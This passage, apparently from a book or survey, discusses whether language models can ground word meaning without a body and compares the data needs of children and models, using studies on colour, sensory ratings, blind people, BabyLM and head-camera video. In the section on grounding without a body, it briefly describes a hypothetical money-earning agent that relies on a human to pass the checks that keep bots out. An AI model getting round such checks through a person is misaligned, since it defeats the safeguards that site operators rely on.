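Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, also in 2020, made a more practical case that text was not enough. They ranked the experience available to a language learner in five levels:

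1. small, carefully chosen collections of text;
2. the text of the web;
3. sights and sounds;
4. a body, physical or simulated, with which to act and see the consequences;
5. other people to talk to and cooperate with.

"Experience Grounds Language" (2020) asks whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner that has only read the web might pick up that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that can also see could compare how the objects change shape, but it might misjudge how hard you can squeeze an orange, because people treat baseballs more roughly. A learner that has handled all three knows that the orange and the baseball feel alike, while the orange and the banana both have a peel.

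The levels usefully describe what a learner receives, but they are hard to test for with questions. Once somebody writes down how an orange feels compared with a baseball, as Bisk and colleagues did, a learner at the second level can repeat the description. A fair test would need facts about objects that nobody has put into words, or a task that involves picking up the orange.

### Can words refer without senses?

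In a 2023 lecture, the philosopher David Chalmers rejected the idea that thinking requires senses. He imagined a pure thinker, a being that has never sensed anything, and argued that it could still do mathematics and logic and think about its own thoughts. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses does not show that it cannot think. Chalmers's argument fits the success of AI without a body in mathematics. It gives less reason to think that such AI can understand physical things such as oranges, since the clearest examples of what a pure thinker could think about are abstract.

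Other philosophers argue that a word can refer to something its user has never met. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out a sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The tracks don't refer to Peano, but a logic student who texts the same sentence does, even if the student has his achievements completely wrong, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since people who knew him used it. A language model also got the name from people who used it to refer to Peano, so it is more like the student than the ants. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this but thinks the history of a name explains only how it is attached to a person, not how a model picks out the facts about that person that matter in a given conversation.

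Coelho Mollo and Millière try to specify what grounding requires inside the model. They call the new form of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a word's connection to a thing in the world, to a sensory image, to other words, to a shared understanding between two speakers, or to a store of facts. They argue that the first, which they call referential grounding, is the one that matters here. An internal state can provide it only if the state carries information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

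Suppose a model has an internal state that becomes active when a text is about rain. People saw rain and wrote about it, and the model learned from their writing, so the state indirectly carries information about rain. Developers then train the model to answer questions accurately. If the state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about rain, it meets both conditions. Unlike a meaningless number, the state can also be wrong, because it can be active when there is no rain.

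In a later account of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without this extra training. Their example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained such a model on lists of moves from Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using its record of the board. However, Othello has a small board and strict rules, unlike most of what people write about.

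On this theory, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. If engineers attach a language model to a robot only to turn spoken requests into motor commands, the robot's movements don't change what the model's states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière think newer robots are more interesting, because their training selects internal states that help them act successfully.

Harnad's zebra example suggests an objection, because a text-only model has the descriptions but has not learned any first words, such as "horse", through the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a sensory image is another internal representation, so linking a word to it leaves open what makes the image about a horse. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks an image needs nothing further to be about something. Harnad could still say that light from the horse reaches an eye but never reaches a text-only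 model. The dispute would then be about whether an indirect connection to the horse, through other people, is enough to ground the word.

Even if a language model has referential grounding, it may not have gained much. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. A thermostat arguably meets both conditions for it, since its sensor carries information about temperature and its designers chose that sensor because the information helps keep a room warm. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. For AGI, how much a system can learn about the physical world from text matters more, and researchers can measure that.

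### Maps of colour, space and time

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the internal vectors that text-trained models produced for colour words. They compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between the same colours on a scale that reflects how different they look to people. The two sets of distances matched better than chance would explain, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A model trained only on text can therefore place orange nearer to red than to blue.

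In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour names with their numerical computer codes, then asked it to name the colours of new codes. The model might have remembered the codes from web pages, so they also tested it after rotating the whole colour space, which made every code wrong but kept neighbouring colours next to each other. The largest model did much better with the rotated codes than with codes assigned at random. It had learned relations between colours that it could apply to a new set of numbers.

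To study space and time, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, people and works. They then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. The probe produced a recognisable map of the world when tested on places not used for fitting. Other probes recovered the years when historical figures died and when songs and films came out. The map was much less accurate within New York City. Accuracy also fell, though it stayed above chance, when the researchers left whole countries out of the fitting, which suggests that some of the original success came from the probe learning roughly where each country is.

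People's travels, weather reports and descriptions of sunsets leave regularities in text. A model that predicts text well enough learns many of them, and so learns how places or colours are related. These results give no evidence that learning such relations is enough to know what red looks like, though that knowledge may not be necessary for a task like choosing paint that doesn't clash with a carpet.

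### Comparing models' ratings with people's

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, explored the limits of what text conveys by having four models rate thousands of English words on 18 features and comparing the results with ratings from two large surveys of people. Seven features were not directly about the senses or movement, including how pleasant or exciting a word is, how big the thing is and how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measured how much they experience it by moving the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, or the torso.

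The models received nearly the same instructions as the people, but they kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing. Each model rated the words four times. Xu and colleagues then checked, for each feature, whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows how many features gave no credible evidence that the model did worse.

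| Model | Images in training | Non-sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models succeeded in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. When the researchers averaged the ratings, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms. A correlation of 1 means that both put the words in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

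The decline was less regular in another analysis, which measured how similar words were when their features were considered together. People may rate both pasta and roses highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. On this measure, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse for the senses than for non-sensory features, but much worse for movement. The two Google models did much worse for both the senses and movement, with no clear difference between those two categories.

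Training on images probably helped. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for features that people associate more strongly with sight, and this link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between features. In the comparison of Gemini with PaLM 2, it accounted for 26%. GPT-4's answers about touch were also closer to people's, even though it had no sense of touch, presumably because pictures contain clues about how things feel. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI had not published enough about its training for Xu and colleagues to isolate the effect of images.

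They offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. If the first explanation is right, better data could supply the missing information, and a later experiment gives that some support. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's sensory and movement ratings. Its agreement with people about which English words were alike rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch sensory ratings alone raised it to 0.58 and also slightly improved agreement on movement.

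The model got no new sensors or limbs, so a model can produce human-like ratings without a body. But the people who supplied the training ratings had bodies, and the model may have learned how to fill in the questionnaire more than it learned about the senses. Its ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models newer than those Xu and colleagues had tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ratings of 14 features that covered the senses, movement, emotion and social life. Larger models did better, and the best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people.

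The researchers found a much wider gap when they stopped telling the models which features to consider. For each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", each model listed four related properties or situations. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they concerned the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, or social life, or were only word associations. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to the human pattern.

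So a model can report, when asked, that people connect a word with a feeling, yet leave the feeling out when no one asks. That could matter for a machine meant to comfort people or write novels, because those tasks depend heavily on what it brings up without being asked. It is weaker evidence of whether a machine can reason about justice, since a lawyer and a poet would also list different things.

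### People born without sight or hands

Most people learn about colour by seeing it and about handling objects by handling them, so it is hard to tell how much they also learned from language. Researchers can separate the two sources by studying people born without sight or without hands.

As Xu and colleagues note, several studies have found that people born blind, or with very little vision, judge colours much as sighted people do. Many know, for example, that orange is more like red than like blue. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults agreed less with sighted adults about the colours of particular things, such as bananas, which blind people have to learn from others. But the two groups reasoned about colour in the same way. Both expected two fruits of the same kind to share a colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons. The blind adults also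 reasoned this way about invented objects from an imaginary island, so they can't just have been repeating facts they had heard.

Blind and sighted people may store knowledge about colour differently. In 2020, Xiaoying Wang and colleagues scanned the brains of both groups while participants thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. Both groups used an area near the front of the temporal lobe that seems to hold knowledge learned through language. Only the sighted group also held the information in areas involved in seeing colour. Blind people, sighted people and language models can therefore give similar answers that draw on partly different knowledge.

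In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that people born with no arms, or with severely shortened ones, could recognise, predict and remember hand actions as well as other people could, despite some differences between individuals. They were testing the theory that people understand someone else's reach or throw by simulating it with the part of the brain that would control their own. The participants couldn't simulate these hand actions that way.

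This is good evidence that understanding an action doesn't always require being able to perform it, but it doesn't show that a mind could do without a body. Blind people can touch and hear the things whose colours they learn about, and someone without hands can watch other people's hands and may use their feet with great skill. Helen Keller's case had the same limitation. No human has learned from text alone, so language models are the only test of learning that way.

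### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, draw the line in a different place from either side. By embodiment they mean presence in the physical world. By grounding they mean giving symbols consistent meanings that depend on something outside the symbols. Their argument has six steps:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
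2. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text by learning its statistics.
3. Motivation requires grounding. An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others, and patterns among symbols don't supply a ranking. Something outside them must, such as a person who sets the goal.
4. Understanding causes requires an agent to act and see what changes. The place where it acts must have consistent rules, but it can be digital.
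5. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad, which again needs grounding, and a way to get more of the good ones. Reinforcement learning has provided the latter in chess and Go without a body.
6. An agent without a body can therefore be intelligent, but an agent without grounding cannot.

The first half of the conclusion follows if the four properties are enough for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan defend this by checking them against five published definitions, including Chollet's. But their list doesn't specify how much of each property an agent needs, or over what range of tasks. A program that learns Go by playing itself has a goal, predicts what will follow a move, learns which moves cause it to lose, and improves with experience. It seems to have all four properties, yet it can only play Go. One of the five definitions, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, requires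 success in a wide range of environments. Chollet's requires efficient learning, and a Go program may need millions of games. The four properties guarantee neither, so the argument doesn't show that a bodiless AGI is possible.

The claim that grounding is necessary needs a further premise. Even if four properties are enough for intelligence, an intelligent agent might not need them, because other properties might also be enough. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, and that everything else on their list needs grounding. Even then, the conclusion follows only if no ability outside their list could do the same job.

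Grounding in their sense also requires little. A chess position on a computer would count as something outside the symbols, and they leave open whether text alone could be enough. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that text alone can be enough, many language models already meet the requirement.

Ma and Narayanan's example of an intelligence without a body is a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Its task is to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell software or fix other people's code, compare the returns and do more of what pays. A cooperative person transfers money for it, proves their identity to websites and passes the checks that keep bots out, but contributes no ideas. The example makes it plausible that planning and commercial judgement don't need a body. It also shows how such a system could act physically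 through a person, who could follow its instructions to plant a tree as well as to open a bank account.

They concede more than their title suggests. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because it is so hard to build a digital world as rich as the real one. They also allow that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for how things fall and slide. They answer that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That is true of an agent that only works online, but it would be an odd claim about a system meant to match people at everything they do.

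### The case for a body in 2026

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The disagreement is partly about words, because they count a simulation as embodied if it senses its surroundings, acts on them and has an identity that lasts through time, while Ma and Narayanan would call some of these systems digital. But Fellous and colleagues also expect a body with physical constraints that interacts with the physics of its world, and a program that browses the web has no such body.

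They have two main reasons. The first is that the only agents everyone recognises as intelligent have bodies and evolved from other animals with bodies. Like the human example on its own, this can't show that a body is necessary. The second, more useful reason concerns learning. An agent that explores a place, changes it and has to cope with the results gets experience suited to its own abilities, along with rewards and punishments that bear on what it does next. It must also predict, because signals take time to travel from its sensors to its muscles or motors. An agent in a sufficiently rich simulation would get much of this too.

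Fellous and colleagues suggest that a body may be what separates actual general intelligence from the simulated kind that language models may already show. It is hard to know what this distinction means when the task is a proof, because a correct proof is correct even if the machine that wrote it only simulates intelligence.

In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), the neuroscientist Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London leans towards thinking that human-like general intelligence needs a physical body. But Gallego adds that a sufficiently realistic digital world might be enough, as long as the system had goals and could interact with that world. Ma and Narayanan propose something similar.

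The enactive view, which the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë developed in 2001, gives the body a deeper role by treating seeing as a skill. When you turn your eyes to the left, everything in view shifts to the right, and seeing means having mastered many such connections between what you do and what you sense. A creature with a different body would have different connections to master. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, combine this view with the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, the possibilities for action that a place offers to a particular creature, so that a ledge looks climbable only to a creature that can climb.

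William Warren measured one such possibility in 1984. He showed pictures of stairs to short and tall men and asked which they could climb without using their hands. Both groups put the limit at a step about 0.88 times their leg length, which is about 70 centimetres for someone with 80-centimetre legs and 84 for someone with 95-centimetre legs. The men saw the stairs in relation to their own bodies, as Gibson would have predicted. A machine without legs can also use this ratio to calculate which steps a given person could climb, but it could not use the ratio to recover from a stumble.

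Rafiee and Sutton, following an argument by Noë and others, apply the enactive view to a system that has only watched traffic lights. It can predict that red will follow yellow, but it has learned nothing about what to do if the light breaks. An agent that learns by acting could press the crossing button, stop the traffic or look for the fault. This is a fair criticism of a system that learns only how scenes usually continue, much like the kittens that rode in a basket. It applies less to a language model, because text contains many reports by people who did intervene. A model can learn from them how drivers should treat a broken light and how engineers repair one. A new fault that nobody has written about is harder, and the model then has to try things.

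Trying things doesn't always require a body. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied. If it does, the enactive view requires machines to learn from the consequences of their own actions, which a program can do by running code and reading the error messages. If only a robot counts, the view implies that any AI without a robot body will perceive less than people do, however much it has read. The evidence from blind people and people born without hands makes it hard to accept that lacking a body limits knowledge in general, but this remains a serious claim about skills such as climbing stairs.

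## 2020 to 2026: how much less experience a child needs

Language models manage without a body partly because they are trained on far more text than any person could read. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. At the top rate, a child has heard 48 million words by the age of four, and Frank (2023) puts the total by the age of 20 at roughly 200 million. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that developers now train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 1.3 tokens a word, even ten trillion tokens come to about 7.7 trillion words, or 160,000 times what the four-year-old has heard.

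The model's training also covers tax law and organic chemistry, so a fairer comparison is how much language each learner needs to acquire the same skill. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks a small model, Pythia-160m, on a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. After about 300 billion tokens, the model preferred the grammatical sentence 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By then it had trained on about 2,300 times the 100 million words that a child hears by age 13.

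### Counting bytes instead of words

Children take in much more than words. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. That gives 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A model's ten trillion training tokens, at two bytes each, come to only 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

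The result depends heavily on the estimated data rate of the optic nerve. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites another estimate of about 2 million bytes a second for both eyes, which cuts the child's total to a tenth. In LeCun's own 2026 version, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child has taken in roughly as much data as all the text on the internet contains.

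| What is counted | Child of four | Language model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 7.7 × 10¹² | Model, 160,000 times |
| Bytes, at 20 million a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | Child, about 60 times |
| Bytes, at 2 million a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ | Child, about 6 times |
| Bytes, LeCun in 2026 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | About equal |

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A baby who stares at a blank ceiling for one minute takes in 1.2 billion bytes at LeCun's original rate. That is as many bytes as 600 million tokens of text, more than twice as many tokens as a person hears by age 20.

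People born blind are a harder problem for the byte count. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, AI researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If children learned quickly because of the volume of that data, people born blind would be at an enormous disadvantage, but they grow up about as intelligent as anyone else. Patel makes the same point and adds that deaf people who sign take in far fewer words, though this is weaker evidence because signs are words too. The case of blind people alone suggests that most of the bytes are unnecessary.

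### Training on a child's recordings

Researchers can avoid choosing a unit by giving a machine recordings of what a child saw and heard. For the SAYCam project, three babies wore head cameras for a few hours a week between the ages of about six months and two and a half years. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes the first systematic attempt to train vision networks on this footage, which amounts to about a week of visual experience. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) extrapolates from 1,301 hours (54 days) of natural video and estimates that the methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of it to match people at recognising objects in photographs. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but those methods were clearly learning very little from each hour of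 video.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tried something easier, connecting words with things in 61 hours of video from one of the babies. That was about 1% of the time the child was awake over the period. One part of their system turned each video frame into a vector, and another turned the words spoken at that moment into vectors and averaged them. Training made the vectors of a frame and its own utterance more alike, and made mismatched ones less alike. For frame i, it reduced

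−log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

where vᵢ is the frame's vector, uᵢ is the vector of its utterance, the sum covers every utterance in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences count. A second term did the same starting from the utterance.

Suppose a frame shows a ball, and the batch holds one remark about a ball, one about milk and one about a shoe. If the network scores all three at 0, the right remark gets a one-third share and the loss is 1.10. If training raises its score to 2 and leaves the others at 0, its share becomes 79% and the loss falls to 0.24. One frame isn't enough to determine whether "ball" means the ball or the rug under it, but the rug is also there when people talk about milk, which is evidence that "ball" doesn't mean the rug. Psychologists use the term cross-situational learning for working out a word's meaning by comparing scenes in this way.

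To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and had it pick the matching frame from four. It was right about 62% of the time on 22 familiar categories, against 25% for guessing. On photographs that looked unlike the child's home, covering 64 kinds of object, it was right only about 35% of the time. Because it averaged the words in a sentence, it could not have told "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from all three babies. A network trained on any one child's video learned to match words with things, though accuracy varied from child to child.

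More video alone did not fix the weak results on new pictures. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, about seven months of waking life in total. In tests on 60 common objects, the best system picked the right photograph 81.6% of the time. But its vision network had already learned from 1.7 billion internet images, and the system learned only the link between words and images from the children's videos. When the vision network was also trained on those videos, accuracy was far lower at every amount of data. Both kinds of vision network could sort the test photographs almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in learning names from real, cluttered rooms.

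Most of what the children heard did not help with learning names. An AI model classified only about 10% of the utterances as referring to something in view. When Frank and colleagues trained only on those utterances, accuracy rose to 88.8%.

The system did not learn at a child's pace, either. One-year-olds know few of the 60 words, although they have been awake for more hours than the recordings last. In their second year they improve much faster than the system did with more data. Frank measured this acceleration in 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, using a formula for the log odds that a child of age t says a given word:

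log odds = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H − δ

Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ a reference age, H a constant for waking hours and δ the word's difficulty. If κ is 1, each hour of experience counts the same, and doubling the age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a child 10% older has 2.7 times the odds. Language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of about 1.

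Some of that acceleration may be in how much children talk rather than how fast they learn words, since parents reported which words their children said. Frank also suggests that children's memory and attention mature, and that children use the words they know to work out new ones. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" in an afternoon at the zoo.

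### A hundred million words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) explains that the larger limit is based on how many words a child hears by age 13.

The first round showed that Pythia's 300 billion tokens were mostly unnecessary for grammar. Some entries beat much larger models on grammar tests, and Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset. They add that the models did not learn in ways a child plausibly could. Many entrants, for example, trained their models on the same text repeatedly. In the second round, which drew 31 entries, scores tended to rise with the computing power used in training.

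The organisers therefore limited the third round to the equivalent of ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the most effective entries changed the network's design or what it had to predict. Many teams arranged the text from easy to hard, but this worked less well. Adding pictures has not been an easy way to improve results, since no entry in the second round beat the organisers' own models that learned from text and images. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the fourth round.

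Large models learn more than grammar from text. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on this amount of text did not reliably learn new tasks from instructions or examples in context. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is nearly ten times the number of words a person hears by age 20.

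### Fifty hours behind the wheel

Florida requires a learner driver to log 50 supervised hours. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares this with Waymo's driverless cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner would cover 1,500 miles, so Waymo's road total is about 130,000 times larger.

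The learner has also spent 16 years seeing, moving about and riding in cars. Patel counts those years as training and still finds that self-driving systems needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. That seems too high for Waymo's road miles. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles would take 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times as long. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at the same speed would take about 3,600 times as long as the learner's 16 years.

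None of these ratios measures how much experience a system needed in order to learn. Self-driving cars keep adding miles after they can drive. Waymo also has to meet a higher standard than a newly licensed teenager, whose risk of crashing is unusually high. And small networks generally need more data to reach the same performance, while the network that steers has to be small enough to fit in the car. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the memory of Tesla's onboard computer at 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion weights, while a brain has roughly 150 trillion connections.

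Byrnes replies that the comparison still shows something missing, because no known general method could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books, then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one existed, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they did. The essay's author thinks such a system might be too big for a car, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. A small onboard computer would explain why nobody sells such a system, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from demonstrating one in a data centre.

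### Why children need less

A comparison that starts at birth may leave out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution trained the brain, but the human genome has little room to store the results. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold 750 million bytes at two bits each. Recording a single bit for each of 150 trillion connections would take 25,000 times that. Patel concludes that evolution supplied something more like the settings and goals of learning than the knowledge itself.

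That is convincing about bulk knowledge, but a few good expectations can save a learner a lot of time. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then redrew it so that the ladders, keys and monsters were unrecognizable. With the main visual cues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. The experiment doesn't show whether players got their expectations from evolution or from childhood.

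Brain size is another possible inheritance. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, E the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. When developers divide computing power between N and D in the best way, the two fractions stand in the ratio β to α. With the original estimates, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the first fraction is 0.82 times the second. An infinitely large network would remove the first fraction, so the second could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the error. The network would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel gives the rounder figure of ten. Size could matter more for a car's network, which is much smaller than the ideal for its data, but on this formula it can't account for a factor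 of thousands in language models.

Children also choose what to look at and what to try. If a dial has 1,000 settings and a buzzer sounds at every setting above some threshold, always testing the middle of the remaining range finds the threshold in about ten tries, while testing at random may take many hundreds. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* raises this kind of active learning as a possible explanation of the gap.

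Moving around helps in a simpler way, by producing many views of the same thing. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes networks trained on simulated views of the bare chambers, each containing a single object, where researchers had raised newborn chicks. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. The paper also cites an estimate that brains learn from what they see about ten times a second. At that rate, a four-year-old has had 576 million views, a third of the number of images used to train the best vision network that Frank and colleagues used, although consecutive views are often nearly identical.

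Head-camera footage already includes the results of the child's choices, yet networks still don't learn to see well from it. The networks can't turn the camera toward whatever they fail to interpret, so active choice may matter a great deal, but these studies haven't tested it.

The evidence on social teaching is mixed. The gain from training only on remarks about visible things suggests that it helps to know what a speaker means, and toddlers who are better at following a speaker's attention tend to learn words faster. BabyLM's third round let entrants use a larger model as a teacher to correct the learner's writing or comment on it, which is a weak substitute for a parent who points at a dog while naming it. These entries generally scored below those that learned from text alone, though one of the round's winners used this approach.

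Better learning rules have the clearest support, because researchers can change the rule while keeping the data the same. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video, about three months of waking life. The network saw one full frame and a random 10% of another from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest. The first frame showed what things looked like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly provided information about how they had moved.

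To find the outline of a cup, the researchers then shifted one patch of the cup and checked which other parts of the picture the network moved with it. Used this way, the network came close to systems trained on human labels at tracking motion and outlining objects, and it correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It did about as well on most tasks when trained on 132 hours of video from a single child. When Aw and colleagues instead hid equal shares of both frames, the same kind of network did substantially worse on the same videos.

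Five years after the estimate of a million years, this network learned some basic visual skills from a few months of video or less. These skills differ from those in the estimate, because the network does not name objects. It also works from two frames at a time, so it cannot remember a toy that has rolled behind a sofa. The researchers wrote the procedures for getting answers out of it. They suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, which would take up far less of the genome than stored knowledge would.

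### A cost paid once

A company pays for the data and computing power to train a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every person has to learn to talk from the beginning. If a million people each hear 200 million words by the age of 20, they hear 200 trillion in total, more than 25 times the 7.7 trillion words in the example above. Divided among a million copies of the model, those 7.7 trillion words come to 7.7 million per copy.

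Patel sets out this reply in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before arguing against it. On this view, it matters little that a model needed a million times more data than a person during training. The important measure is how quickly it learns within a session, and models compare much better with people on that measure. A good model can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once, and by late 2026 models could learn some unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people.

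The reply works for skills that many customers need and that a company can teach with plentiful data. Patel objects that much valuable work offers neither plentiful data nor a way to repeat the task. A model can try a coding problem a thousand ways, each on an identical copy, and learn which one worked. An election campaign takes months, and nobody can rerun it with a different speech. A model could still do well at such work if practice on repeatable tasks had taught it to learn quickly from a few real events, which Patel regards as an open question.

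## 2022 to 2026: learning how the world works by watching video

Babies cannot explain what they expect objects to do, but they tend to look longer at events that seem physically impossible. In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind the screen. In one event the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped where it should have touched it. In the other the screen kept going until it lay flat, because the experimenters had secretly moved the box out of the way. The babies looked longer at the second event, even though the full swing had already bored them. They seemed to expect that the hidden box still existed and would block the screen.

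Psychologists call this the violation-of-expectation method. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) cites several studies in which infants under six months distinguished events that respect the solidity of objects from events that violate it. Longer looking is indirect evidence, though. Some critics argued that the babies in the drawbridge experiment looked longer because they preferred a motion they already knew. Total looking time can also hide a reaction. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites a 2012 experiment in which moment-to-moment changes in infants' pupils revealed responses that an average would have hidden.

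The method needs no language, so researchers can use it on machines. They show a network that has learned to predict video two clips that are identical except for one event, which is physically possible in one and impossible in the other. They then measure the network's prediction error instead of looking time. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains, researchers assume that a network that has learned how objects behave will make larger errors on the impossible clip.

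### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

In 2022 Yann LeCun published a plan for a machine that would learn such expectations mostly by watching. The machine's central part is a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions. Another part scores those results, and a third searches for actions with good scores. A machine like this could avoid driving off a cliff without ever having tried it. The world model was the hard part, and LeCun proposed to train it with a method called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

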